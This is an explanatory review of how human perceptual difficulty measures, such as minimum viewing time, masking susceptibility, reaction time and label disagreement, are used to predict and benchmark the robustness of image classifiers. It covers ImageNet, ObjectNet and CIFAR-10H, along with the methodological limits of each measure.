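# Using human perceptual difficulty to predict and benchmark the robustness of vision models

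## What human difficulty measures are and why robustness researchers use them

Human perceptual difficulty is how hard it is for people to recognise what an image shows. Gordon (2023), in *Image recognition accuracy*, describes a viewer who sees a fuzzy shape on a couch, perhaps a pillow or a coat, and takes a couple of seconds to recognise it as a friend's cat. Vision scientists measure this difficulty by flashing images for fractions of a second, timing people's answers, or counting how often people disagree. Researchers who study robustness, meaning how well a computer vision model keeps working when its input changes, use these measurements in the hope of predicting which images a model will get wrong and building test sets whose difficulty they know in advance.

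### Accuracy and two ways to lose it

The basic task is image classification, in which a model receives an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Most of the models are deep neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. The best-known test for them is ImageNet, a set of web photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that in 2012 a network named AlexNet brought the top-five error rate, the share of images whose true label is not among the model's top five answers, down to 16.4% from 25.8% the year before. By the time of that review, the best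 models were below 1%.

Those figures describe test images much like the training images. Distribution shift means that the two differ systematically. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The network's accuracy fell to chance, one in sixteen, although a network trained on uniform noise handled it better than people do.

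An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. For a model f and an image i that it correctly labels l, the attack succeeds if f(i + δ) ≠ l while the size of the change δ stays within a limit ε. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that ResNet-50, a standard network, labels an African crocodile after an attack with ε = 0.01, which means that no pixel changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. A person still sees bananas in the altered image. Wichmann and Geirhos also object to calling naturally hard photographs "adversarial". Attacks work on arbitrary images, including ones that anybody recognises at a glance, so adversarial vulnerability and human difficulty are different by definition, and any link between them has to be shown by experiment.

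### Four measures

Psychophysics is the experimental measurement of how perception depends on properties of the stimulus, such as its contrast or how long it stays on the screen. Four of its measures matter for work on vision models.

To measure viewing time, experimenters flash an image for a set duration and ask what it showed. The minimum viewing time (MVT) is the shortest exposure at which more than half of the people tested recognise the object. In masking experiments, a pattern called a backward mask appears immediately after the image and interrupts further visual processing of it. A larger drop in accuracy compared with unmasked trials indicates that this later processing mattered more. Reaction time is the time between the appearance of the image and the person's response. Experimenters measure disagreement by asking several people to label the same image, which requires no precise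 timing. Widely varying labels indicate that the image is hard or ambiguous.

Some of these measures are correlated. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) showed people objects for 50 ms in seventeen conditions, one plain and the others cluttered, partly hidden or scrambled. In conditions with longer reaction times, a mask also impaired recognition more (r = 0.92). This correlation is between averages for the seventeen conditions, so the two measures could still rank individual photographs differently.

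### Why difficulty might matter to a machine

Visual signals pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, from V1 at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where neural activity reflects what object is being viewed. A single pass up this chain is called a feedforward sweep. Recurrent processing also uses feedback and repeated passes, so it takes longer.

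People and macaques recognise objects accurately from exposures shorter than 100 ms, as Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) note in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. Vision scientists call this single-glance ability core object recognition. Because it leaves little time for feedback, many of them attribute it mainly to a single feedforward sweep through the visual system. *Beyond core object recognition* treats occluded and crowded objects as cases that probably need more than one sweep. Most image classifiers make only one pass from input to output. If people need recurrent processing to recognise hard images, a model without it should fail on them, and a long human viewing time would be a sign of likely model error.

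Kar et al. (2019) looked for the extra processing directly. They compared people, two macaques and AlexNet on 1,320 images, and picked out 266 "challenge" images on which the primates did far better than the network, along with 149 control images on which primates and network did about equally well. People took 25 ms longer to respond to the challenge images, and the monkeys 12 ms longer. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the monkeys' IT activity in successive 10 ms windows to find when the classifiers first matched the monkeys' own accuracy. The median time was 115 ms after the image appeared for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT neurons began to respond equally early to both sets, so a later initial response does not explain the delay, and Kar et al. attribute it to recurrent circuits. But they chose images that were hard for AlexNet and found that people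 were slightly slower on them, which is weaker than showing that networks fail on images that people are slow to recognize.

Shortening or interrupting the view also provides evidence of recurrence. Maniquet and colleagues found that a mask lowered accuracy in the eight harder conditions, such as objects seen through small apertures, but had no significant effect in the nine easier ones. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that information about an object's category emerged later in high-level visual cortex when the view was briefer. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses brain recordings to link recurrent activity to a shift towards more complex features in an object-selective area.

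A model does not necessarily need recurrence to cope with hard images. Maniquet and colleagues also tested fifteen networks on their task, some of them recurrent. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, and recurrence made no significant difference once they controlled for size. VGG16, a large and purely feedforward network, scored best. Wichmann and Geirhos explain on theoretical grounds that recurrence may save neurons and energy but cannot make an unsolvable task solvable, because any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network that computes exactly the same thing. Kar et al. themselves noticed that very deep networks predicted late IT responses better than shallower feedforward ones did, which suggests that extra layers do some of what extra processing time does in the brain.

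Recent work also suggests that the single sweep is too simple a description. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V4 and IT in two macaques and found two phases of transfer within what researchers usually treat as one sweep. V4 activity at 46 ms predicted IT activity at 74 ms, and V4 activity at about 80 ms predicted IT activity at about 120 ms. The first phase carried mostly low-level features and the second more categorical ones. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) fits a model with fast feedback to human perception under masking. By its estimates, a mask does not impair easy discriminations if it appears at least 40 ms after the image, but harder ones require a delay of 60 to 100 ms. On this account, difficulty depends on whether the brain has to revise its first hypothesis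 about the image. These figures are parameters fitted to one illusion, so they can't be assumed to hold for photographs.

The recurrence argument gives researchers a reason to expect models to make errors on images that people recognize slowly, and they can test this without knowing the mechanism.

### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

Benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models, give a more practical reason to measure how difficult people find images. Suppose a model scores 80% on one test set and 69% on another. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the new images are harder in themselves, because they are blurred or half hidden, or are clear images of a kind the training set lacked.

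This is close to a real case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set with 10,000 new images from the same photo-hosting site, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Across models the new score was about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, which takes 80% to 68.6%. They split the change in error rate into three parts:

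L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L(S) and L(S′) are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L(D) and L(D′) are its error rates over the whole populations of images from which the two sets came. The first bracket measures how far years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images. The last is random sampling error, which with 10,000 images is about one percentage point in either direction. The more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new set, whereas over-tuning should have hurt the newest models most, since they had the longest history of tuning behind them. That leaves the middle bracket, the difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. But the middle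 bracket includes every systematic difference between the two sets of images, so difficulty is one of several possible explanations.

ObjectNet, a test set designed to break the usual link between objects and their surroundings, raises the same problem more sharply. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph household objects in their own homes, with the room, camera angle and object rotation chosen at random. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and no training images. The performance of networks trained on ImageNet fell by 40–45% on the shared classes. Barbu and colleagues considered the set easier than ImageNet in some ways, because the objects are centered and mostly unobstructed, but harder in others, because the angles and settings are unusual. Model scores alone could not show whether people would find the set easier or harder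 overall.

Human measurements can help show whether models do worse on a new dataset because its images are harder or because they are unfamiliar. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long people needed to view images from ImageNet and ObjectNet to recognise the objects in them. People found the two sets about equally hard, while models did clearly worse on ObjectNet, which suggests that most of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. However, the comparison covered only 50 classes, and the researchers cropped each image around its object, removing clutter that might have slowed people down. The models' deficit on ObjectNet also grew as images got harder, so difficulty and unfamiliarity compound each other, and simple subtraction can't separate their effects.

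Mayo and colleagues call their scale absolute because it does not change when models change. Researchers can also compute difficulty scores from a network, for example from how late in training it learns an image. ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet by these scores, but that is because the network itself does badly on ObjectNet, which is the result that needs explaining. Human difficulty also depends on experience, since a lifetime of seeing chairs the right way up affects what people find easy, so even an absolute scale measures only how hard images are for people.

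### Two questions to keep apart

Experiments can test whether human difficulty predicts model failure, and the answer may differ between ordinary photographs, noisy ones and adversarial perturbations. A separate design question is whether benchmark builders should scale their tests to human perception.

Whether human viewing time predicts a model's errors is a separate question from whether it is the right benchmark for the model. Viewing time might predict errors very well and still be the wrong benchmark for a machine that inspects X-rays of engine parts, because what a person could see in 50 ms is irrelevant to that task. It might also predict nothing, and a hospital that wants software to take over from human readers would still need to know whether the software handles every image those readers can. Human performance is not the upper limit either, since the noise-trained networks of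 Geirhos and colleagues beat people on the noise they had trained on. Mayo and colleagues answer yes to both questions, and recommend that people who collect images for medicine or autonomous driving actively add hard ones. Their measurements bear on whether viewing time predicts errors, but choosing it as a benchmark depends on a judgement about what such systems are for.

### From degraded images to viewing time

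In 2014, Cadieu and colleagues found that the latest networks represented object categories about as well as recordings from macaque IT cortex did, on 1,960 computer-generated images. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested people and networks on degraded images. They showed people each image for 200 ms, followed immediately by a noise mask, to limit feedback in the brain and keep the comparison fair to feedforward networks. A modest amount of added noise reduced the accuracy of the network VGG-16 from 90% to 44%, and that of people from 81% to 75%. The 2018 study extended this to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 trials. People were more robust than the networks to nearly all the degradations, by small margins for reduced contrast and larger ones for blur and noise.

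That gap has since narrowed. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 retest of 52 networks. The networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on distorted images, though they still made mistakes on different images than people did.

In all these experiments the researchers made images hard by damaging them. ObjectNet, released in 2019, used undamaged photographs but did not measure how hard each one was for people. Mayo and colleagues presented a first version of the viewing-time measure at a workshop in 2022. A related abstract, *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, reported that images people recognise quickly are more resistant to adversarial attacks than those they recognise slowly. The full study followed in 2023, with 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images. It attributed nearly 90% of benchmark performance to images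 that people find easy. In most model families, larger versions closed the performance gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy images but barely narrowed it on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, a vision-language model that compares images with text.

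## Measuring difficulty by viewing time and masking

An image's measured minimum viewing time depends partly on how the researchers cropped the image, what they showed after it, how many people viewed it and how fast the screens refreshed. Mayo and colleagues had to decide all of these when they measured viewing times for ImageNet and ObjectNet, and most of their choices removed one source of error but had other drawbacks.

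### The MVT experiment, step by step

They used 50 object classes that the two datasets share and took 50 images per class from each dataset, 5,000 in all. The classes are household objects such as bananas, padlocks and plungers, which almost anyone can name, and they chose ones that people would not easily confuse. A wrong answer therefore usually means the person failed to see what the object was. But the viewing times are a poor guide to how long people need to make fine distinctions. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and telling two terriers apart may take far longer than telling a banana from a padlock.

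The researchers used every ImageNet validation image in the chosen classes, but for ObjectNet they picked at random from images in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. That filter may have removed some of ObjectNet's harder photographs, which is a reason to be cautious about the result that people find the two datasets equally hard.

Next they drew a box around each object, extended it to a square, cropped the image to it and resized the result to 224 by 224 pixels. In a brief flash, people can look at only one spot. An object near the edge of a photograph would fall in their peripheral vision, so its viewing time would partly measure how far off-centre it was. Cropping prevents this, but it also removes clutter and the need to search for the object. Small objects also look blurred, because enlarging a crop adds no detail.

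The participants worked at home through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, after a warning about flashing images. Every image was meant to span 8 degrees of visual angle, a little less than a fist at arm's length. Because the participants' screens and viewing distances were unknown, each person first matched an on-screen card to a real credit card, which gave the size of a pixel, and then took a blind-spot test, which gave the distance between eye and screen. The calibration becomes less accurate if people lean forward afterward, because the images then span a larger angle.

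Each trial began with a cross in the centre of the screen for 500 ms, to bring the person's gaze to where the object would be. The image then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds. The five short exposures correspond to 1, 3, 6, 9 and 15 frames on a standard 60 Hz screen. They also allow only one fixation, though 250 ms is borderline, since people looking around naturally move their eyes every 200 to 250 ms, according to Cadieu and colleagues. The 10-second exposure is a control that shows whether people can recognise the image at all.

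No exposure falls between 250 ms and 10 s, so an image in the slowest category might need 300 ms of viewing or eight seconds. People can also move their eyes during a 10-second exposure, so an image that requires a second glance gets the same score as one that requires longer processing of a single glance.

A backward mask followed each image immediately and lasted 500 ms. Without it, people could keep processing the visual trace that outlasts a flash, so the exposure would not limit their processing time. The researchers made each mask from the image it followed. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, or phase. The researchers kept the strengths, added a random number to each phase and recombined the waves. This gives a cloudy texture with as much coarse and fine detail as the original but no object. Because every image had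 its own mask, some masks may have interfered more than others.

The random numbers used to shift the waves in these masks ran from 0 to 1, but Mayo and colleagues give no unit. If the unit is a full cycle, the scrambling is complete, but if it is a radian, no wave moves by more than about a sixth of a cycle and the object stays visible in its own mask. Anyone rebuilding the masks can check this in the public code or by looking at a few masks.

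After the mask, the person chose from a grid of 50 class names, with unlimited time and instructions to guess if unsure. Forcing a choice removes differences in how willing people are to answer when unsure, and blind guessing succeeds only 2% of the time. Partial information still helps, since someone who saw only a long thin shape can still pick "ruler" over "pillow". The order of the names changed on every trial, so nobody could favour a familiar position. Response times therefore include a search through the grid, which makes them a poor measure of recognition speed.

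Each session contained 50 images, one from each class and half from each dataset, spread evenly over the six exposures. No one saw the same image twice, because remembering the first view would help with the second. The seven people who saw an image for 50 ms were therefore different from the seven who saw it for 100 ms, so any difference in results between the two exposures partly reflects differences between people.

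The researchers paid 2,647 workers about $15,000 for about 210,000 judgements, or roughly 7 cents a judgement. They then dropped 229 images, mostly for wrong labels, bad crops or repeated viewing by one worker, but also because some were unrecognisable. This left 4,771 images in the final dataset, each judged by seven people at each exposure. Some of the unrecognisable images may have been faulty, but dropping images because nobody can recognise them removes some of the hardest ones, and a study that does so should report how many it dropped for that reason.

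A pilot on 340 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, used the same procedure with 41 names. Accuracy at each exposure was almost the same as for ImageNet.

### How much noise seven answers leave

In one place, Mayo and colleagues count an image as recognised when "half" of its viewers name the object, and in another, when "more than half" do. With seven viewers, both rules require four correct answers, but with an even number they differ, so a study has to pick one.

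The majority rule protects well against guessing. If all seven people guessed, at least four would be right only about five times in a million. Mayo and colleagues also treat a single correct answer as a sign that something was recognisable, which is much less safe, because at least one of seven people guessing will be right 13% of the time.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. Suppose 60% of people can recognise a certain image at 100 ms. The chance that at least four of seven viewers do so is

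P(X ≥ 4) = Σ C(7, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(7−k), summed over k = 4 to 7,

which comes to 0.71. So in 29% of experiments the image would fail at an exposure where most people can in fact recognise it.

Errors at neighbouring exposures add to this. For example, if 20% of people recognise an image at 17 ms, 40% at 50 ms, 60% at 100 ms and 75% at 150 ms, its true MVT is 100 ms. The table shows how often the image would receive that value, at the original experiment's pay rate.

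| People per exposure | Majority recognises it at 100 ms | Correct MVT | MVT too short | MVT too long | Pay per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 49% | 31% | 20% | $3 |
| 21 | 83% | 68% | 18% | 14% | $9 |
| 51 | 93% | 86% | 7% | 7% | $22 |

With seven viewers, the image ends up in the wrong bin about half the time. The assigned time is more often too short than too long, because the rule picks the shortest exposure that passes, and each shorter exposure is another chance to pass by luck. About 8% of the time, a majority would recognise this image at 50 ms but not at 100 ms, so a study needs to state how it handles such reversals.

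This image is deliberately hard to place in a bin. When recognition jumps from 10% at one exposure time to 90% at the next, seven people's responses will almost always put the image in the right bin. But in any real set, recognition of some images will rise slowly with exposure time, and misplacing those images makes the bins more alike than they should be. The difference in model accuracy between easy and hard bins will then tend to look too small.

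Mayo and colleagues offer a second score that discards less information, the number of wrong answers among the 42 given for an image. The example image would score about 16, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so two such images would have to differ by about seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This score can handle reversals and images that most people miss even at 10 seconds. But it has no natural unit and depends on the exposures chosen. Five of the six were 250 ms or less, so it mostly measures performance in a single glance. Fitting a smooth curve of accuracy against exposure for each image would also use all 42 answers and still give a time in milliseconds.

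Paying for more viewers per image is worthwhile when the difficulty of individual images matters, for example when a benchmark publishes a difficulty label for each one. If the aim is only to compare the average difficulty of two datasets, errors on individual images partly cancel, so the money is better spent on more images.

### The laboratory check and slow monitors

Averaging over more people does not correct for screens that show the image for the wrong length of time. To check for such timing errors, Mayo and colleagues brought 12 people into a laboratory to view 200 of the images on a fast gaming monitor, with an experimenter present and the blinds closed. Three people saw each image at each of four exposure times.

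At 17 ms, the laboratory participants were about half as accurate as the online workers. At 10 seconds, they were nearly 100% accurate, about ten percentage points better than the online workers. Accuracy did not differ significantly at the intermediate exposures, though a comparison with 600 laboratory judgements per exposure could have missed small differences.

They attribute the gap at 17 ms to slow monitors. Some screens fade an image in and out instead of switching it on and off, so they display it for about twice the intended time. High-speed recordings of screens supported this explanation. An extra frame matters much less at longer exposures, since it turns 17 ms into 33 ms but 150 ms only into 167 ms. Online data therefore can't reliably separate images that need 17 ms from those that need twice as long, so it makes sense to combine the two shortest bins, as Mayo and colleagues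 do in one of their analyses.

Distraction probably explains the other gap. If online workers miss one trial in ten for reasons unrelated to the image, then an image that 55% of attentive people recognise will get just under 50% correct answers and be assigned to the next longer viewing-time bin. Online viewing times can thus be too long because of distraction, except at the fast end, where workers' screens can make them too short. Researchers could estimate the lapse rate with catch trials that show very easy images for a long time. Mayo and colleagues' 10-second condition partly serves this purpose.

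The laboratory timing was also imperfect. A 144 Hz monitor refreshes every 6.9 ms, so it can show an image for 14 or 21 ms but not for 17. The researchers filmed the screen at 200 frames a second and found that the exposures matched their intended durations, but a camera at that speed can't resolve differences much smaller than 5 ms. A light sensor on the screen would measure the durations more precisely. Anyone who reports exposures below 50 ms should use one and give the number of frames as well as the milliseconds.

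### Masking susceptibility

MVT is a duration. Masking susceptibility is a loss of accuracy, the amount by which recognition falls when a mask follows an image and the exposure stays the same. For image i shown for a time t,

Mᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t, no mask) − Aᵢ(t, mask),

where A is the share of people who name the object correctly.

Images with the same MVT can differ in how much a mask impairs recognition. For example, a very faint photograph and a clear one of a half-hidden chair could both have an MVT of 150 ms. People may miss the faint object at 50 ms with or without a mask, because the flash provides too little information. They may recognise the chair from the same 50 ms flash if the screen then goes blank, and miss it only when a mask interrupts their processing. The argument that hard images require recurrent processing applies to the chair. In the MVT experiment a mask followed every image,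 so its data can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

To measure an image's susceptibility to masking, the experimenter fixes one exposure time, often around 50 ms, and mixes masked and unmasked trials at random, showing each image masked to some people and unmasked to others. At that exposure, the unmasked image should be neither too easy nor too hard. If everyone recognises it, a mask may disturb their processing without causing any errors, and if nearly everyone misses it, accuracy can barely fall. The same drop in accuracy can also mean different things depending on where it starts. A fall from 95% to 85% cuts the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.4, but a fall from 60% to 50% cuts them by only 1.5, so it is safer to report the change in odds as well.

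A difference between two noisy percentages is noisier than either. With seven people per condition, an estimate of a true drop from 90% to 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 130 people per condition for every image, so many masking studies report averages over types of image. But the same slow monitors and distracted people affect both conditions, so taking the difference cancels some of the errors that distort a viewing-time threshold.

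*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) compared recognition with and without a mask at exposures of 25 to 150 ms. Twenty-one people saw animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, either whole or with only scattered patches visible, followed by a blank screen or a noise mask. Without a mask, they identified the category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible (chance was 20%), and shortening the exposure made little difference. The mask sharply reduced accuracy on partial objects at exposures up to 100 ms, but it affected accuracy on whole objects only at the shortest exposures.

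They also computed a masking index for single images, from a separate experiment with 33 people. The index is one minus the normalised area under the curve of masked accuracy against exposure. It runs from 0, for an image that people always recognise, to 0.8, for one on which they perform at chance. Because the index includes no unmasked trials, an image that is hard for any reason gets a high value. The index is therefore closer to Mayo and colleagues' count of wrong answers than to a measure of the mask's effect.

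Tang and colleagues compared this index with the timing of brain responses in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their visual cortex. At two electrodes, images with a higher index produced later responses (r = 0.37), even after they adjusted for image difficulty. The correlation accounts for about 14% of the variance, and it held only for images of the category that each electrode responded to most strongly. But the timings came from single trials and the behavioural data came from different people, both of which would make any real relationship look weaker.

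A second design held the exposure constant. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei and colleagues showed camels, deer, cars and motorcycles for 34 ms, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of the object. In half the trials, a 17 ms blank and then a 102 ms mask followed the image. The mask reduced accuracy for the covered objects but had no significant effect for the uncovered ones. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the information that distinguishes the objects peaked at 139 ms for uncovered objects and 199 ms for those that were 60% covered. The mask reduced this information for the covered objects between 185 and 237 ms, around the time of the later peak.

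More than one laboratory has found this delay. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* cites a series of experiments in which object-specific responses emerged 50 to 100 ms later when the object was partly hidden.

### What a mask interrupts

Using masking susceptibility to measure recurrent processing assumes that the mask stops later processing but leaves the first feedforward sweep intact. Rajaei and colleagues describe three accounts of masking. In the oldest, the mask's signal travels through a fast visual channel and catches up with the image's signal in a slower one, without feedback. In the second, the mask disrupts signals returning from higher areas. In the third, neurons that respond to the mask inhibit neighbours that respond to the image. The last two accounts involve recurrent connections, long-range in the second and short-range in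 the third.

Rajaei and colleagues argue against the purely feedforward account because a mask that interfered with the first sweep should also have impaired recognition of the uncovered objects. This argument isn't decisive, because their participants saw only four objects, many times each, and a mask could considerably weaken the signal from an uncovered camel without making anyone mistake it for a car. A covered camel starts with a weaker signal, so the same interference would produce more errors.

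There is also direct evidence that brief viewing affects the first sweep of processing. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* showed images in rapid succession and found that the initial response peaked earlier as viewing time got shorter, which the researchers interpret as an early disruption of visual activity. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports that recurrence begins right after the first information reaches the cortex and contributes even when objects are in plain view. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites experiments in which magnetic pulses to the scalp indicated that recurrence is involved in recognition as early as 100 ms. No mask delay therefore cleanly separates feedforward from recurrent processing.

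The link that Maniquet and colleagues found between masking and reaction time also needs careful interpretation. Their masked and unmasked trials came from different groups of people, 231 in all before exclusions. To check that the groups were comparable, they gave all of them an unmasked control condition and found no significant difference. The correlation fell only to 0.86 when the two most extreme conditions were removed. However, they tested for a masking effect separately in easy and hard conditions, divided at 90% accuracy, and the easy conditions had little room to show one.

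Later work has also criticised the modelling evidence. Tang and colleagues added recurrent connections to the top layer of AlexNet, so that over repeated steps its representation of a partial object moved towards that of a whole one. The network recognised 58% of the partial objects when they fed in the mask after 256 steps and 37% when they fed it in after two, a decline similar to the human one. This shows that recurrence could produce the human pattern, but Tang and colleagues say that a feedforward network might too. Maniquet and colleagues found that larger networks, with or without recurrence, better reproduced the human order of difficulty across conditions. Among recurrent networks, however, the larger ones were worse at matching which objects people confuse with one another.

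A large masking effect is good evidence that people need more processing than a brief, interrupted view allows. Determining whether that processing is recurrent requires evidence about timing in the brain.

### Object solution time

Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, developed a timing measure for single images that doesn't use a mask. An image's object solution time is the moment when the classifiers they trained on IT activity first matched the monkeys' accuracy.

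The researchers showed each image for 100 ms and recorded from 424 sites in the two monkeys. The target accuracy is lower for images that the monkeys often get wrong. Challenge images are those on which AlexNet did far worse than the primates. About 97% of the control images and 91% of the challenge images reached their target accuracy at some point, and the rest have no solution time.

Solution time is a fairly stable measure. Solution times computed from a random half of the sites correlated at about 0.77 with those from all of them, although the overlap between the two sets inflates this correlation. The 30 ms delay for challenge images also remained when the monkeys looked at the images without a task. Across single images, solution time was not correlated with when IT neurons began to respond (r = 0.009). IT neurons also fired about 17% more strongly to challenge images around 150 ms,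 which Kar et al. think may reflect extra input from recurrent circuits.

Mayo and colleagues describe MVT as related to object solution time, but the two are on different scales. Solution time is measured from the appearance of the image and includes the time signals take to travel from the eye to IT, whereas MVT counts only how long the image is on screen. A person can recognise an image from a 17 ms flash even though IT takes over 100 ms to identify the object, because processing continues after the flash. Images with longer MVTs could also have longer solution times, but testing this would require measuring both on the same images. Measuring solution time also requires electrodes in a monkey's brain, so it can help validate a benchmark's difficulty labels but can't be used to produce them at scale.

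Research on monkeys is useful mainly because experimenters can interfere with the suspected circuit. In a later experiment, which *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes, Kar and DiCarlo inactivated part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while macaques recognised objects. Performance fell on images for which a solution emerges late in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and hardly changed on those for which it emerges early. Because this intervention targeted one area, whereas a mask may disturb several processes at once, it gives stronger evidence that recognising the slow images depends on signals from outside the first sweep, at least in monkeys.

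## Measuring difficulty by reaction time and disagreement

Researchers can measure reaction time and disagreement even on slow home monitors, because the image can stay visible until the person answers. Both measures also take little extra work to collect, since ordinary labelling produces them. However, they reflect more than how hard an image is to recognise. Cautious people respond slowly to everything, and people disagree about clearly visible images that fit two categories.

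### What a reaction time contains

Reaction time includes the time a person takes to perceive the object, decide what it is, find the matching label or key, and move a hand to it. The first two steps depend on the image, while the last two depend mostly on how the experimenter set up the task. *A temporal hierarchical feedforward model explains both the time and the accuracy of object recognition* cites evidence that noisier objects take longer to register in the inferior temporal cortex and lead to slower, less accurate decisions.

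Finding the answer on the screen and moving the mouse to it can take up most of the measured reaction time. In CIFAR-10H, a large public set of human labels, people clicked one of ten words arranged around a small picture. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, tabulated the reaction times: 7% were under a second, 44% were between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and 9% were over 3 seconds. They estimate that finding the word and moving the mouse added about a second. The hard images of Kar et al. slowed people by only 25 ms, and ordinary variation in mouse movement could easily hide an effect of that size.

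A viewing-time threshold measures how long people need to see an image to recognise it, whereas reaction time measures how long they take to answer. Someone may need only a 50 ms glimpse to recognise a banana and still take 700 ms to press the right key. Reaction time can also rise when the threshold does not, as when a person sees an animal clearly but hesitates between two names for it, and a longer look would not help.

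### Evidence, caution and errors

The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of how long such decisions take. It applies to tasks with two possible answers. Noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds, and the person then gives the answer that belongs to that bound. If x is the evidence so far,

dx = v dt + dW,

where the drift v is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and dW is random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The evidence starts at 0. The person answers correctly if it reaches +a first and wrongly if it reaches −a first. It follows that

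mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av)).

The observed reaction time is the decision time plus a non-decision time. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that the non-decision time covers movement and other stages that do not depend on the stimulus.

An image that is hard to recognise produces a low drift, and a cautious person sets wide bounds. According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, experimenters can change the drift by making the task harder, and change the bounds by telling people to favour speed or accuracy. The table shows three cases.

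| Case | Bound a | Drift v | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, ordinary caution | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.8% |
| Hard image, ordinary caution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 27% |
| Clear image, extra caution | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.2% |

Extra caution makes the decision take more than 50% longer even though the image is no harder, so the image would seem fairly difficult if judged by reaction time alone. Error rates distinguish the two cases because errors increase with difficulty and decrease with caution. A study that uses reaction time as a difficulty score should therefore always report accuracy as well.

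The two formulas can also be combined to recover the drift from the error rate p and the mean decision time T:

v = √[ (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p) / 2T ].

This gives 2 for both clear-image cases and 0.5 for the hard one. It works only if the non-decision time is subtracted first. If 0.4 units of hand movement remain in the time for the first case, the estimated drift falls from 2 to about 1.5, and the clear image looks harder than it is. The EZ method avoids guessing the non-decision time by using the spread of the reaction times, which a constant delay doesn't change. The formula also fails for images that nobody gets wrong, because the logarithm becomes infinite. Tasks with ten possible answers need a more complex model, but caution lengthens reaction times in those tasks too.

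People differ in caution, and *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a psychometric construct* found that in most of its datasets these differences carried over from one task to another. It therefore makes sense to express each reaction time relative to the same person's average before combining data across people. This correction assumes that everyone saw a similar mix of images. Experimenters should also mix easy and hard images at random, because people can become more cautious throughout a block if they notice that it is hard.

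### CIFAR-10H and label entropy

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck. Peterson and colleagues considered the images' low resolution (32 by 32 pixels) an advantage because people rarely mislabel sharp photographs from clearly separate categories, so measuring disagreement on those would take far more labels.

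Each of 2,571 online workers labelled 200 images, 20 from each category, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. After every 20 trials, they labelled an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Each image received about 51 labels. Workers earned $1.50 a session, or 0.75 cents per label, about a tenth of what Mayo and colleagues paid per judgement in their viewing-time experiment.

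The version in TensorFlow's dataset library includes each trial's reaction time, worker code and position in the session, so users can correct for differences in workers' speed and for the effect of practice. The raw records need some cleaning. Twelve trials have negative reaction times. Butkus and colleagues also counted 514,200 image trials, exactly 200 for each of the 2,571 workers, which suggests that the 14 inattentive workers are still in the file.

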